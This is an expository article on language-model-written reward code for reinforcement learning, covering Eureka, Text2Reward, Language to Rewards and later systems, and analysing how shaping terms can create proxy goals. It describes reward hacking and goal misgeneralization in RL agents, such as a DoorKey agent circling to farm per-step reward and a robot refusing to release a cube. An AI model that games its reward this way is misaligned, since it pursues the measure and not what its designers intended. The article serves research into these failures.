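# Reward Code Written by Language Models and the Proxy Goals It May Create

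## Rewards, shaping terms and learned goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. For most of the field's history, people wrote the rule for calculating the reward by hand. Since 2023, systems such as Language to Rewards, Text2Reward and Eureka have used a language model to write it as a short piece of code. The code usually adds up several terms. One rewards finishing the task, and the others speed up learning by rewarding progress toward that goal. But these extra terms reward the agent for things that nobody wanted for their own sake, and an agent may keep doing those things where they no longer serve any purpose.

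DoorKey, a gridworld from the MiniGrid collection, is a simple example. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick things up and toggle a door, and it sees a patch of 7 by 7 tiles. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure. An agent that reaches the goal in a tenth of the allowed steps gets 0.91, and one that uses nine tenths of them gets 0.19. An agent that finds the key and opens the door but then runs out of steps gets 0, the same as an agent that only turned in place.

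### Why sparse reward makes learning slow

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: given what the agent observes, it assigns a probability to each action. One run through the puzzle is a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the expected return of a policy its value and treat a reward function as a ranking of policies by value. Training searches for policies higher in that ranking. This view is useful because it lets us judge a reward function by whether it puts policies in the right order.

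DoorKey's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. A dense reward gives some signal at most steps. An agent that starts out acting at random learns nothing from a sparse reward until it happens to complete the entire sequence of key, door and goal. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, show that in the worst case, with A actions, T steps and only one sequence that earns a reward, a learning algorithm may have to try nearly all of the Aᵀ sequences. For six actions and 100 steps, that is about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ sequences.

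The real DoorKey is much easier than this because many sequences reach the goal, but it gets hard quickly as the grid grows. Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO, a standard training algorithm, on a fixed layout of each size. PPO needed about 70,000 steps to find the best policy on the 5×5 grid and about 835,000 on the 8×8 grid. On the 16×16 grid, it had not found the best policy after five million steps.

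DoorKey is hard more because its reward is rare than because it comes late. In another of their examples, every correct action earns a point, but the agent receives the total only at the end. That task is still easy because random attempts with more correct actions score higher, so the algorithm can distinguish slightly better attempts from slightly worse ones. Under DoorKey's own reward, nearly all random attempts score zero, so the algorithm usually can't distinguish them.

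### Shaping terms

The usual remedy is to pay the agent along the way. Call the code that computes the reward at each step the reward program. A shaping term is a part of that program that pays for progress or style and not for completing the task. In gridworlds it might pay for moving closer to the goal, for opening doors or for picking up objects (Laidlaw and colleagues tried all of these). A milestone bonus is a shaping term that pays once, when the agent first reaches a subgoal. A three-term reward program for DoorKey could look like this:

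```python
def reward(goal_reward, event, memory):
    r = goal_reward                        # task term
    if event == "key taken" and not memory["key"]:
        r += 0.20                          # milestone bonus
        memory["key"] = True
    if event == "door opened" and not memory["door"]:
        r += 0.25                          # milestone bonus
        memory["door"] = True
    return r
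```

The memory matters. Without it, the agent could shut the door and open it again for another 0.25, as often as it liked.

The two amounts come from a reward program in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, wrote the program on its first attempt. The original program also gave the agent a reward of 0.01 for each step on which it held the key, and subtracted a small amount late in the episode.

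Shaping can greatly improve an agent's performance. After 3,000 training episodes on the 8×8 grid with the sparse reward alone, Wang and colleagues' agents solved 2.3% of episodes. With shaping terms that a person had written and tuned, they solved 100%.

The drawback is that the program now rewards three things, and the designer wants only one of them. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes each added shaping component as something new for the policy to exploit. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises against shaping in general, arguing that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them.

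Knox's example is a gridworld with no discounting. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, its return is minus the time taken, so the best policy is the fastest one. If it instead receives +1 for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping back, it gets the highest return by moving back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

Most designers don't separate shaping rewards from the reward for the task itself. Knox reports on eight autonomous driving papers that used shaping, none of which explicitly separated the two.

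### The objective, the program and the learned goal

In DoorKey, "the agent's objective" could mean at least three things. The first is the intended objective, which is for the agent to reach the goal square quickly. The designer wants this whether or not any code expresses it. The second is the reward program. The third is whatever the trained policy actually steers towards, which nobody wrote down.

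A learned goal has to be inferred from behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a goal as consistent with a policy if the policy's behaviour performs that task well. The policy doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire it. On this reading, a policy can have several goals at once. An agent that solves every DoorKey level is reaching the green square, fetching keys and going through doors, and its success in training doesn't show which of these it would keep doing if they no longer coincided.

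Reward misspecification occurs when a reward program ranks an unintended behaviour above the intended one. One of the DoorKey programs that Wang and colleagues collected gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. At their discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of these rewards is worth up to 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved about 5% of episodes. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward. The hacking started when the agent found the fault, which had been in the code since before training.

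Skalse and colleagues offer a formal version, in which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random between actions, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every reward program fails this test, so it can't separate good programs from bad ones. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training actually produces does well or badly.

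It seems better to treat the reward program as a proxy, a quantity that correlates with the intended objective in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes this view of both hand-written and learned rewards. The practical question is then whether training is likely to reach the policies that the program ranks wrongly.

Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the reward program and the learned goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that meets new conditions, goes on acting capably, and earns low reward because it appears to be optimising something else. *CoinRun* (2023) has a compact way of putting it. The agent behaves everywhere as if it were maximising some other reward R′, and only in training does this coincide with maximising the real reward R. (Both papers call R itself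 "the intended objective". That does no harm when the reward is correct, but generated code may not be, so the two need separate names.)

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task. An agent that has never seen an open door and freezes in front of one has lost a capability, so it would not count as pursuing the wrong goal.

### One behaviour, two explanations

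Suppose an agent trains on DoorKey until it solves every level, then starts a level where the door is already open. It ignores the open door, fetches the key, and only then heads for the goal. A change like this between training conditions and the conditions of use is called a shift.

If the agent trained on the three-term program, the code may well be the cause, because it still gives a reward of 0.2 for the key. With a limit of 640 steps, each extra step lowers the goal reward by about 0.0014, so before discounting, the bonus outweighs the loss from a detour of up to about 140 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the goal 15 steps away, it outweighs a detour of only about 20. Within that range, the detour scores higher under the program than the direct walk, so the agent is doing what the code rewards. This is misspecification, but it did no harm in training, where the agent had to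 fetch the key anyway.

If the agent trained on the sparse reward alone, it gets no reward for the key, and the detour lowers its return. The reward was then fine, but the policy learned the wrong goal from it. The agent's path would look the same in both cases.

Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how highly the behaviour scores on the reward. The score is high if the reward was misspecified and low if the goal misgeneralized, so one can check by running the reward program on the new trajectory.

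This works well for large failures and less well for small ones. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low reward". The omission matters in DoorKey, where a 20-step detour lowers the sparse-reward agent's undiscounted return by about 0.03 out of a possible 0.98. Whether that counts as low probably depends on how much harm the detour would do in a task that somebody cares about.

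A level with five keys gives a mixed case. The three-term program rewards only the first key, so an agent that trained on it and now collects all five is losing reward. Judged by the score, this is goal misgeneralization, but the goal looks a lot like a line of the code.

### Learned reward models

Code is not the only way to get a reward. A learned reward model is a neural network that outputs the reward, after training on preferences or demonstrations. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, set out the usual recipe for preferences. A judge looks at two trajectories, ω¹ and ω², and says which is better. The network R assigns a reward to each step, and the totals for the two trajectories yield a predicted probability that the judge prefers the first:

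P(ω¹ ≻ ω²) = exp(ΣR over ω¹) ÷ [exp(ΣR over ω¹) + exp(ΣR over ω²)]

If the network gives one DoorKey run a total of 2 and another a total of 1, it predicts a 0.73 probability that the judge will prefer the first. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the judge's answers.

A language model can write a reward program, or it can act as the judge for a learned reward model, as GPT-4 Turbo did for Nait El Barj and Sautory. In a reward program, a line of code sets how much the key is worth. A learned reward model may also value the key, but that value is spread across the network's weights, so one has to probe for it.

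### Two questions

Reward code seems easier to audit than a learned reward model, because anyone who sees that a program gives a reward of 0.02 for each step forward can guess how an agent might respond. But such an audit only checks whether the program matches the intended objective, not what goal the agent learns from it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on an easily readable reward, ten points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and the agents still learned to run to the end of the level whether the coin was there or not. Reading the reward would not have revealed this, because the reward was correct.

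Langosco and colleagues expect policies to pick up proxies that are denser than the intended objective or simpler to learn. Shaping terms are often designed to be both, which raises the worry that agents will keep pursuing them as goals when conditions change. But such proxies can also form without a shaping term to encourage them. In one of the group's experiments, agents hoarded keys although they were rewarded only for opening chests. Experiments are needed to test whether shaping terms make such proxies more likely.

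A reassuring answer to the second question wouldn't settle the first. A policy that maximises its reward program will also maximise any mistaken terms in it. The two questions are still related, because anyone who can read the program's terms can use them as a list of candidate goals to test the trained agent for, whereas a learned reward model provides no such list.

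## How language models write and revise reward code

People have mostly designed reward functions by trial and error. In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal. Three systems from 2023 used GPT-4 for part of this work. They differ in how freely the model may write the reward code and in how the code is evaluated.

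### Filling in a fixed template

The most restricted design comes from Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*. People write the terms in advance, and the language model chooses among them and sets their targets. Every reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is the action. Each rᵢ is a residual, which for most terms is the difference between a measured quantity and its target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest when the residual is zero, and wᵢ is the term's weight.

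A four-legged robot's torso is about 0.3 m high when the robot stands normally and 0.65 m high when it stands upright on two legs. If the target is 0.65 m and the robot is still on all fours, the residual is −0.35. With a squared penalty and a weight of 1, the term contributes −0.12 to the reward, and this rises to zero as the robot stands up.

Two language models turn the user's request into such numbers. The first, the Motion Descriptor, uses the request to fill in an English form with blanks for torso height, heading, foot positions and so on, dropping any optional lines that the task doesn't need. The second, the Reward Coder, uses the completed form and a list of functions to write code that calls those functions with the right numbers. The researchers preset the weights so that the terms have similar magnitudes. The Reward Coder mainly adjusts the targets, though it can switch a term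 off by setting its weight to zero.

The first step turns out to matter. For the instruction to turn on a faucet, the two models together produced these two lines:

```python
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "faucet_handle")  # hand near the handle
set_joint_fraction_reward("faucet", 1)           # faucet fully open
```

The Reward Coder on its own produced only the second line. It made the same mistake with drawers, often rewarding an open drawer but not the hand's movement towards the handle. The missing line is a shaping term. In this system it comes from people, because the form they wrote for the robot hand always starts with a sentence about what the palm should approach.

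A model-predictive controller, MuJoCo MPC, uses the resulting reward directly, without training a policy. It simulates possible sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest total reward, executes the start of it, then plans again from the new state. This matters for goal misgeneralization because the controller uses the reward program for as long as the robot moves, so there is no separately learned goal that could differ from it. The controller can still exploit a badly written reward. It also found movements too violent for real hardware, so for tests on a physical arm the researchers added their own term favouring slow, steady motion.

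Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a dexterous hand. They generated ten reward programs per task and ran each one 50 times. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model called ready-made movement skills.

Users can also correct the robot as they watch it. Teaching it to moonwalk took four instructions, the last of which explained that a moonwalk means moving backward while the feet swing as if walking forward. The main limitation is that the model can only reward what people have prepared a term for, and each new type of robot needs a new form.

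### Writing free-form code

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) dropped the template and let the model write an ordinary Python function that returns the reward. Experts tell the model what the reward function can measure by describing the environment as a set of Python classes. For example, a robot has joint positions and a gripper opening, a cube has a position and a velocity, and a function checks whether the gripper is holding an object.

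The prompt contains this description, the user's instruction, some mathematical functions and general advice. For manipulation tasks, the advice lists the usual parts of a reward, such as the distance from the gripper to the object, the object's distance from its goal state and a penalty on the robot's actions. People therefore still suggest which kinds of shaping terms to include. The prompt can also include one worked example, the reward program for the most similar task in a library.

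The system runs the new code and returns any error messages to the model until the code works. This cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. A standard algorithm then trains a policy on the program. Unlike the controller in Language to Rewards, the trained policy runs without the reward program, so what it has learned can differ from what the program rewards.

After a policy is trained, a person watches a video of it and comments in plain language, and the language model rewrites the reward program. One instruction was to make a four-legged "ant" lie down, without saying which way up. The user specified this after seeing the first result, and the next policy made the ant lie that way. In another task, a robot had to stack one cube on another and let go. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when the model had started from a worked example, and by less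 when it had not.

The researchers gave these comments themselves, acting as ordinary users who see the video and the learning curve but not the code. The procedure can therefore catch a fault in the code only if the fault shows up in behaviour during training.

Policies trained on the generated code matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, in both success rate and learning speed. The expert rewards had a slight advantage in this comparison because Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings on them. On six locomotion tasks that had no expert reward for comparison, the researchers judged from videos that the policies succeeded in 94% to 100% of trials.

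In a door-opening task, a generated reward program outperformed the expert's, but this result depends heavily on how success is measured. The generated program left out the expert's final stage, in which the robot steadies the door. This made the task easier to learn, and the robot finished it slightly differently. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the door was meant to be steady at the end.

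### Searching over many programs

Text2Reward revises one program at a time and waits for human feedback between revisions. Eureka, from NVIDIA and several universities, writes many programs and ranks them automatically. To rank them, it needs a fitness function, a separate measure of task success that people have already written. For the task of opening a cabinet, the fitness function returns 1 if the door is open beyond a certain point and 0 otherwise.

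GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, the part of the environment's source code that defines the state variables, and some general tips. It doesn't see any existing reward code. One tip asks it to return the value of each term separately along with the total. The search then works like this:

```text
prompt = tips + task description + environment code
best = none
repeat 5 times:
    write 16 reward programs from the prompt
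    for each program that runs:
        train a policy on it
        score the policy with the fitness function
    winner = highest-scoring program of this round
    if winner scores higher than best: best = winner
    prompt = original prompt + winner + its training statistics
return best
```

Writing 16 programs at once protects against bugs. Some crash, but in every environment at least one program from the first round ran. Ma and colleagues repeated the search five times per task and reported the best result, so each reported result is the best of up to 400 programs (5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 programs).

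The training statistics show the fitness and the value of each reward term at ten points during training. In one search, the task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. The term for speed grew from about 1 to over 200, while the term for upright posture stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the posture term was having little effect. It rescaled both terms and added a penalty on effort, and the fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

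The feedback prompt recommends rescaling, rewriting or discarding any term whose value barely changes, on the grounds that training can't optimize it. This is sensible for speeding up learning, but a term can also stay flat because the robot already does what the term rewards, and the values alone don't distinguish the two cases.

Removing the statistics for each term from the feedback lowered the average score on one set of tasks by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than a single round of 32.

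The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator and 20 from Dexterity, a benchmark for pairs of robot hands. The headline result was that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of tasks, or 24 of the 29, though this count includes ties.

The other headline figure is an average normalized improvement of 52%, which uses this score:

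normalized score = (F_Eureka − F_sparse) ÷ |F_human − F_sparse|

F_human is the fitness of a policy trained on the expert reward, and F_sparse is the fitness of a policy trained directly on the fitness function. If F_human is 6, F_sparse is 2 and Eureka's policy reaches 8, the score is 1.5, or a 50% improvement. Some scores were extreme (one program for opening the cabinet reached almost 12), so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, and the 52% depends partly on that limit.

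The comparison has biases in both directions. The training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka could pick from hundreds of programs using the same fitness function that decided the final comparison, while the experts had one program per task. GPT-4's first attempts were on average worse than the expert rewards and overtook them only after several rounds. The results therefore reflect the search more than GPT-4's skill at writing a reward in one attempt. They also date from 2023, and later models are much better at coding.

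Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which no one had managed with a human-written reward. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then practised the spinning sequence, with the same reward program for both stages. Policies trained on only one stage didn't complete a single spin.

### What the search selects for

Eureka searches for the reward program R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy produced by training on R and F measures that policy's fitness. It keeps a program if the policy scores well, regardless of how the code is written.

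One consequence is that the search favors shaping terms. Every program gets the same amount of training, so its fitness score depends on how quickly a policy can learn from its reward. A sparse reward that ranks all policies correctly may still score lower than a shaped one. In the DoorKey experiments described earlier, agents with equal training nearly always failed on the sparse reward and always succeeded with shaping terms. A search of this kind would discard the sparse program, even though it was the one that rewarded only what the designer wanted.

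Mistakes can survive too. In another of Eureka's searches, a robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations. GPT-4 added a penalty for turning it too fast, which was zero up to a speed of 5 and above that equal to

exp(−10 × (speed − 5))

The minus sign makes this penalty shrink as the speed increases. It is close to 1 just above the threshold and about 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so very fast spinning is barely penalized. The fitness nevertheless rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and the paper presents the change as an example of targeted editing. The rise may have been luck, since each program was trained only once during the search. Either way, the mismatch between the term's name and its effect was not visible in the fitness score.

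The search also never tests how a policy handles a shift, because it scores each policy in the simulator where the policy was trained. Some environments vary the starting position or the target, but they do so during training too. If two programs lead to equally fit policies, the search scores the programs equally, even if one of the policies would fetch a key when the door is already open. DrEureka, a later extension, varies the simulated physics to help policies work on real robots. Text2Reward ran some of its policies on a physical arm, which is a real shift, but only as a final demonstration that played no part in choosing the program.

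Finally, someone also wrote the fitness function, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a reward. In one Dexterity task, the hands are supposed to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the fitness function only checks whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. A policy that held the spout there without pouring would count as successful. Starting from the expert reward, Eureka raised the success rate on this task from 11% to 91% by this measure.

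In another task, DoorOpenInward, the description that GPT-4 receives as its instruction is about closing an open door. But the fitness function counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which presumably means that the doors are open. If so, GPT-4 writes programs for closing the doors, and the search ranks them by how well they open the doors.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want, and they tested an alternative on the running humanoid. A person described in words what was wrong with the gait, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new robot ran a little slower than the one from the automatic search, so it scored lower on the fitness function, which measured only forward progress. Most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two still preferred it, and its gait looked safer and more stable.

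### Ranking programs without a fitness function

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 try to do without a human-written fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes one called LEARN-Opt, in which the language model writes the measure of success as well as the reward code. LEARN-Opt needs only an English description of the robot and its task, not source code.

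LEARN-Opt generates eight reward programs per round for five rounds and trains a policy on each. One model proposes a way of measuring success, and another turns the proposal into code that scores and ranks the policies. The system does this three times for three independent rankings, and the program ranked first most often goes on to the next round.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran both LEARN-Opt and Eureka with GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, ten times on each of five tasks. They then evaluated the final programs with their own measures, training new policies with random seeds that the search hadn't used. "Original" in the table is the reward that comes with the simulator.

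| Task and measure | Original | Eureka, best of 10 | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: error in pole angle, ×10⁻³ (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
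| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best program beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks, although many of the differences are within the margin of error. On every task, the average program from either system did worse than the original reward. The best program from ten runs usually did at least as well as the original reward, but LEARN-Opt's best humanoid program and Eureka's best cabinet program still fell short. The researchers used their own measures to identify the best program. Someone without a measure of success would have a harder time telling which of the ten to keep.

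When Cardenoso and Caarls gave LEARN-Opt their own measures to use during the search, its average speed on the ant task rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the results varied much less between runs. The measures that the model writes for itself are apparently usable but less reliable. The programs also showed signs of overfitting to the search conditions. The best cabinet program kept the drawer open for 82% of steps with the random seed used in the search but for 52% with new seeds, and a new seed is a much milder change than a shift in the task itself.

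Another option is to show the policies to a model that can interpret video. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) did this for a racing game (the lead author is not the Ma who led Eureka). Agents were meant to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship, which is hard to put into a formula. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward programs and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents, using video and driving data. A Bradley–Terry model, the formula that learned reward models use for preferences, turned these comparisons into a ranking. A person watched the top agent and wrote comments for the next round.

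A filter chose which five programs to use for training by checking how well each program's rewards agreed with GPT-4.1's earlier preferences. A reliable filter would save a lot of computation, but this one needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than guessing, and each round supplied only ten.

The benchmark was GT Sophy, a champion-level agent that Sony AI had trained on a reward designed by experts. In ten repetitions of the full process, all ten final agents kept their collisions and time off the track within limits based on GT Sophy's driving, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of the person, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits. With human comments but only one program per round, as in Text2Reward, eight did.

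GPT-4.1 could take over the ranking, but the system still needed a person for reliable results. GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% agreement between the judges themselves. It relied mainly on the driving data, and agreement fell to 63% when it had only video.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on video. It deals with instructions about style, such as asking a four-legged robot to trot. A robot that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs could earn a high reward for forward motion without trotting. After each training run, a video model describes what the robot does and how this differs from the request.

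ROOT also keeps a record of every attempt, including the failures, in a tree where each new program branches off from an earlier one. Eureka's prompt contains only the best program from the last round, so Eureka can't easily return to an older idea. In ROOT, one language model proposes which earlier program to revise and how, a second criticizes the proposal, and a third decides. When the search ends, ROOT picks the policy whose description best matches the request.

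On seven simulated tasks, a video model gave ROOT's policies an average of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the request, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. Human evaluators preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of pairwise comparisons, a fairly small advantage. Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured performance directly from the simulator. By these measures, ROOT came first on three tasks, including trotting, where it scored 86.8% against Eureka's 79.6%. At least one earlier method did better on each of the other four.

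The same results give some reason to doubt the video scores. For trotting, the policy from Language to Rewards scored 4.61 out of 5, almost the same as ROOT's 4.67, but its measured accuracy was only 9.8%. Accuracy is the product of separate scores for staying upright, keeping the right speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so failing at any one of these can bring it close to zero. Even so, the judge's nearly equal scores don't reflect an important difference between the two policies.

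A better video judge could detect dragging hind legs that a measure of speed would miss. But it would still evaluate the robot only in the conditions shown in the videos, so it could not detect a learned goal that affects the robot's behavior only after conditions change.

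## What the terms in a generated reward program measure

A reader can work out from a reward program what each term rewards in any conditions, which isn't possible from a video. Ma and colleagues print many of Eureka's programs in full, and Xie and colleagues do the same for Text2Reward.

### One program, line by line

To show how GPT-4 edits a reward, Ma and colleagues use a program for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. In simplified form, the edited version is:

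```python
rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
rotation_reward = exp(-30 * rot_diff)

min_distance = min(norm(fingertip_pos - object_pos))
distance_reward = exp(-10 * min_distance)

if spin_speed > 0.5:
    speed_penalty = exp(-5 * (spin_speed - 0.5))
else:
    speed_penalty = 0

total = 0.5*rotation_reward + 0.3*distance_reward - 0.2*speed_penalty
```

The first two lines compare orientations. The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers, and the dot product of two quaternions is 1 when they are identical. `rot_diff` is then 0 and the rotation term has its highest value, 1. The term falls to 0.60 when the object is 30 degrees off and to 0.01 at 90 degrees, so it gives little guidance until the object is close to the target orientation. Every orientation can be written as two quaternions, one the negative of the other. If the object's and target's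 quaternions have opposite signs, the term is almost 0 even when the orientations match. How often this happens depends on how the simulator chooses the signs.

The next two lines reward the hand for having a fingertip near the object, presumably because it can't turn something it isn't touching. With distances in metres, the term is 0.61 at 5 cm and 0.14 at 20 cm. The constant 10, called a temperature in Eureka's prompt, sets how quickly the term falls off. At a temperature of 20, the values would be 0.37 and 0.02. But in the humanoid program described earlier, GPT-4 divided by the temperature instead of multiplying, so a higher temperature there makes the term fall off more slowly.

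The program's first draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object directly to the total reward, so as printed it rewarded the hand for keeping its fingertips away from the object. The figure labels the later edit to this term a change of functional form, but the edit also reversed what the term rewards.

The speed penalty in the edited version is still backwards, because it shrinks as speed rises. After weighting, it subtracts 0.2 from the reward per step just above the threshold, 0.016 at a speed of 1 and 0.0001 at a speed of 2. The hand can avoid it by turning the object very slowly or by spinning it fast. The Eureka search described earlier made the same mistake, and Ma and colleagues don't comment on it in either case. A penalty of 1 − exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) would have grown with speed.

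The program also has no term for success. It appears to belong to a benchmark task in which the hand gets a new random target each time it reaches the current one, and the fitness function counts successes in a row. A hand that held the object just outside the margin for success would get about 0.49 per step from the rotation term, but if it succeeded, it would face a new target and the term would usually drop to almost zero. The hand could therefore get more reward by stopping just short. However, a policy that Ma and colleagues trained on the rotation term alone still reached about nine targets in a row, so training doesn't always find the behavior that gets the most reward.

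### Seven kinds of term

Most terms in the printed programs belong to one of seven kinds. Each measures something easy to compute from the simulator's state as a proxy for something harder to define. The examples in the table come from Ma et al. and Xie et al. The last column is hypothetical, since neither group tested these changes.

| Kind of term | Example | What it stands in for | A change that would separate the two |
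|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a target | Distance from gripper to cube | Progress towards picking up the cube | An obstacle that the arm has to go around, moving away from the cube first |
| Contact or grasp | +1 per step while the gripper holds the cube | Control over the cube | A cube that is already where it should be |
| Stage bonus | +2 per step while the robot is within 0.2 m of a chair it has to push | Having completed an earlier step | A chair that someone has already moved to its target |
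| Velocity | Forward speed of a humanoid | Covering ground | A course with a bend or a finishing line |
| Posture | Height of the humanoid's torso | A stable, upright gait | A low doorway |
| Effort penalty | 0.01 × the size of the action, subtracted | Smooth and safe movement | A heavier object that needs more force |
| Survival | A fixed penalty when the humanoid falls | Being able to carry on with the task | Slippery ground, where standing still is the safest choice |

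The robot receives the stage bonus for the chair at every step on which the condition holds, rather than once, as with a milestone bonus. It can therefore keep collecting the bonus by waiting next to the chair.

Some stand-ins are weak even when conditions don't change. One Text2Reward task was to make a one-legged robot do a backflip. GPT-4 rewarded the speed at which the foot joint rotates, with a comment that this means a flip is happening. A robot that only twitched its foot would also earn this reward, and the term ignores the direction of rotation, so it can't distinguish a backflip from a front flip. Xie and colleagues nevertheless judged all 100 test runs successful.

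*RDA* (2026) describes a system that explicitly links reward terms to subgoals. A model that can interpret images splits an instruction, such as walking to a package and pushing it with both hands, into a sequence of subtasks. It then writes one term for each subtask and combines the terms in a weighted sum.

### The conditions around a term

What a term measures also depends on when it applies. For opening a cabinet door, one of Text2Reward's programs gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the door handle is still. The expert's program also rewards stillness, but only once the door is open far enough. Without that condition, the robot earns the reward before it touches the door and loses it while the door is moving. Robots trained on programs like this one, written without a worked example, still learned to open the door, probably because other terms rewarded opening it.

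Xie and colleagues tested how much such conditions matter. They removed every if-else statement from the expert programs and added up the terms. The simplified programs worked about as well as programs GPT-4 had written without an example on three easier tasks, such as lifting a cube, but failed on three harder ones.

The cube-stacking task shows how a useful term can discourage the last step of a task. In the initial program, a robot that held the cube in the right place earned about 3 per step: 1 each for being close to the cube, gripping it and having it in position. Letting go raised this to 5, but only if the cube stayed still in the right place. If it slipped, the robot earned at most 1. The robot learned to stack the cube and keep holding it. After a person pointed this out, GPT-4 changed the program to give 5 for a cube that was stacked and still, and another 5 for releasing it.

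### How generated rewards compare with human ones

Ma and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was writing new rewards or only rewording familiar ones. For the nine Isaac Gym tasks, they collected every simulation step that occurred while a policy trained on a Eureka reward. They computed the Eureka reward and the human-written reward for each step, then the Pearson correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the two rewards rise and fall together, and a negative correlation means one tends to fall when the other rises.

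Most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human rewards but produced policies that performed better. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and in a few cases it was negative. Ma and colleagues take the negative cases as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that go against human intuition.

The two negatively correlated programs that they print suggest more ordinary explanations. The cabinet-opening program has a correlation of −0.30, but its terms are conventional. They reward having the gripper near the handle, the fingers around the handle and the drawer open. Their scale is unusual, because the drawer term, exp(20 × opening), reaches about 2,400 at the point where the fitness function counts the drawer as open, while the other two terms never exceed 1. The steps with an open drawer therefore largely determine the correlation, which makes it weak evidence of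 whether the two rewards encourage different behavior.

The other program, which has a correlation of −0.26, is for turning an object in the hand, and it seems to contain mistakes. Its distance term gives the full reward to any fingertip more than 0.1 from the object and less to a closer one, although a separate penalty partly makes up for this. Its rotation term gives a reward of 1 both to an object that matches the target and to one that is half a turn away. The highest reward, 1.65, goes to an object that matches the target but has a quaternion of the opposite sign. This may be why the program works, since turning the object towards this match brings it to the right orientation. The policy trained on it had higher fitness than one trained on the human reward, but it's hard to see a design principle in the code.

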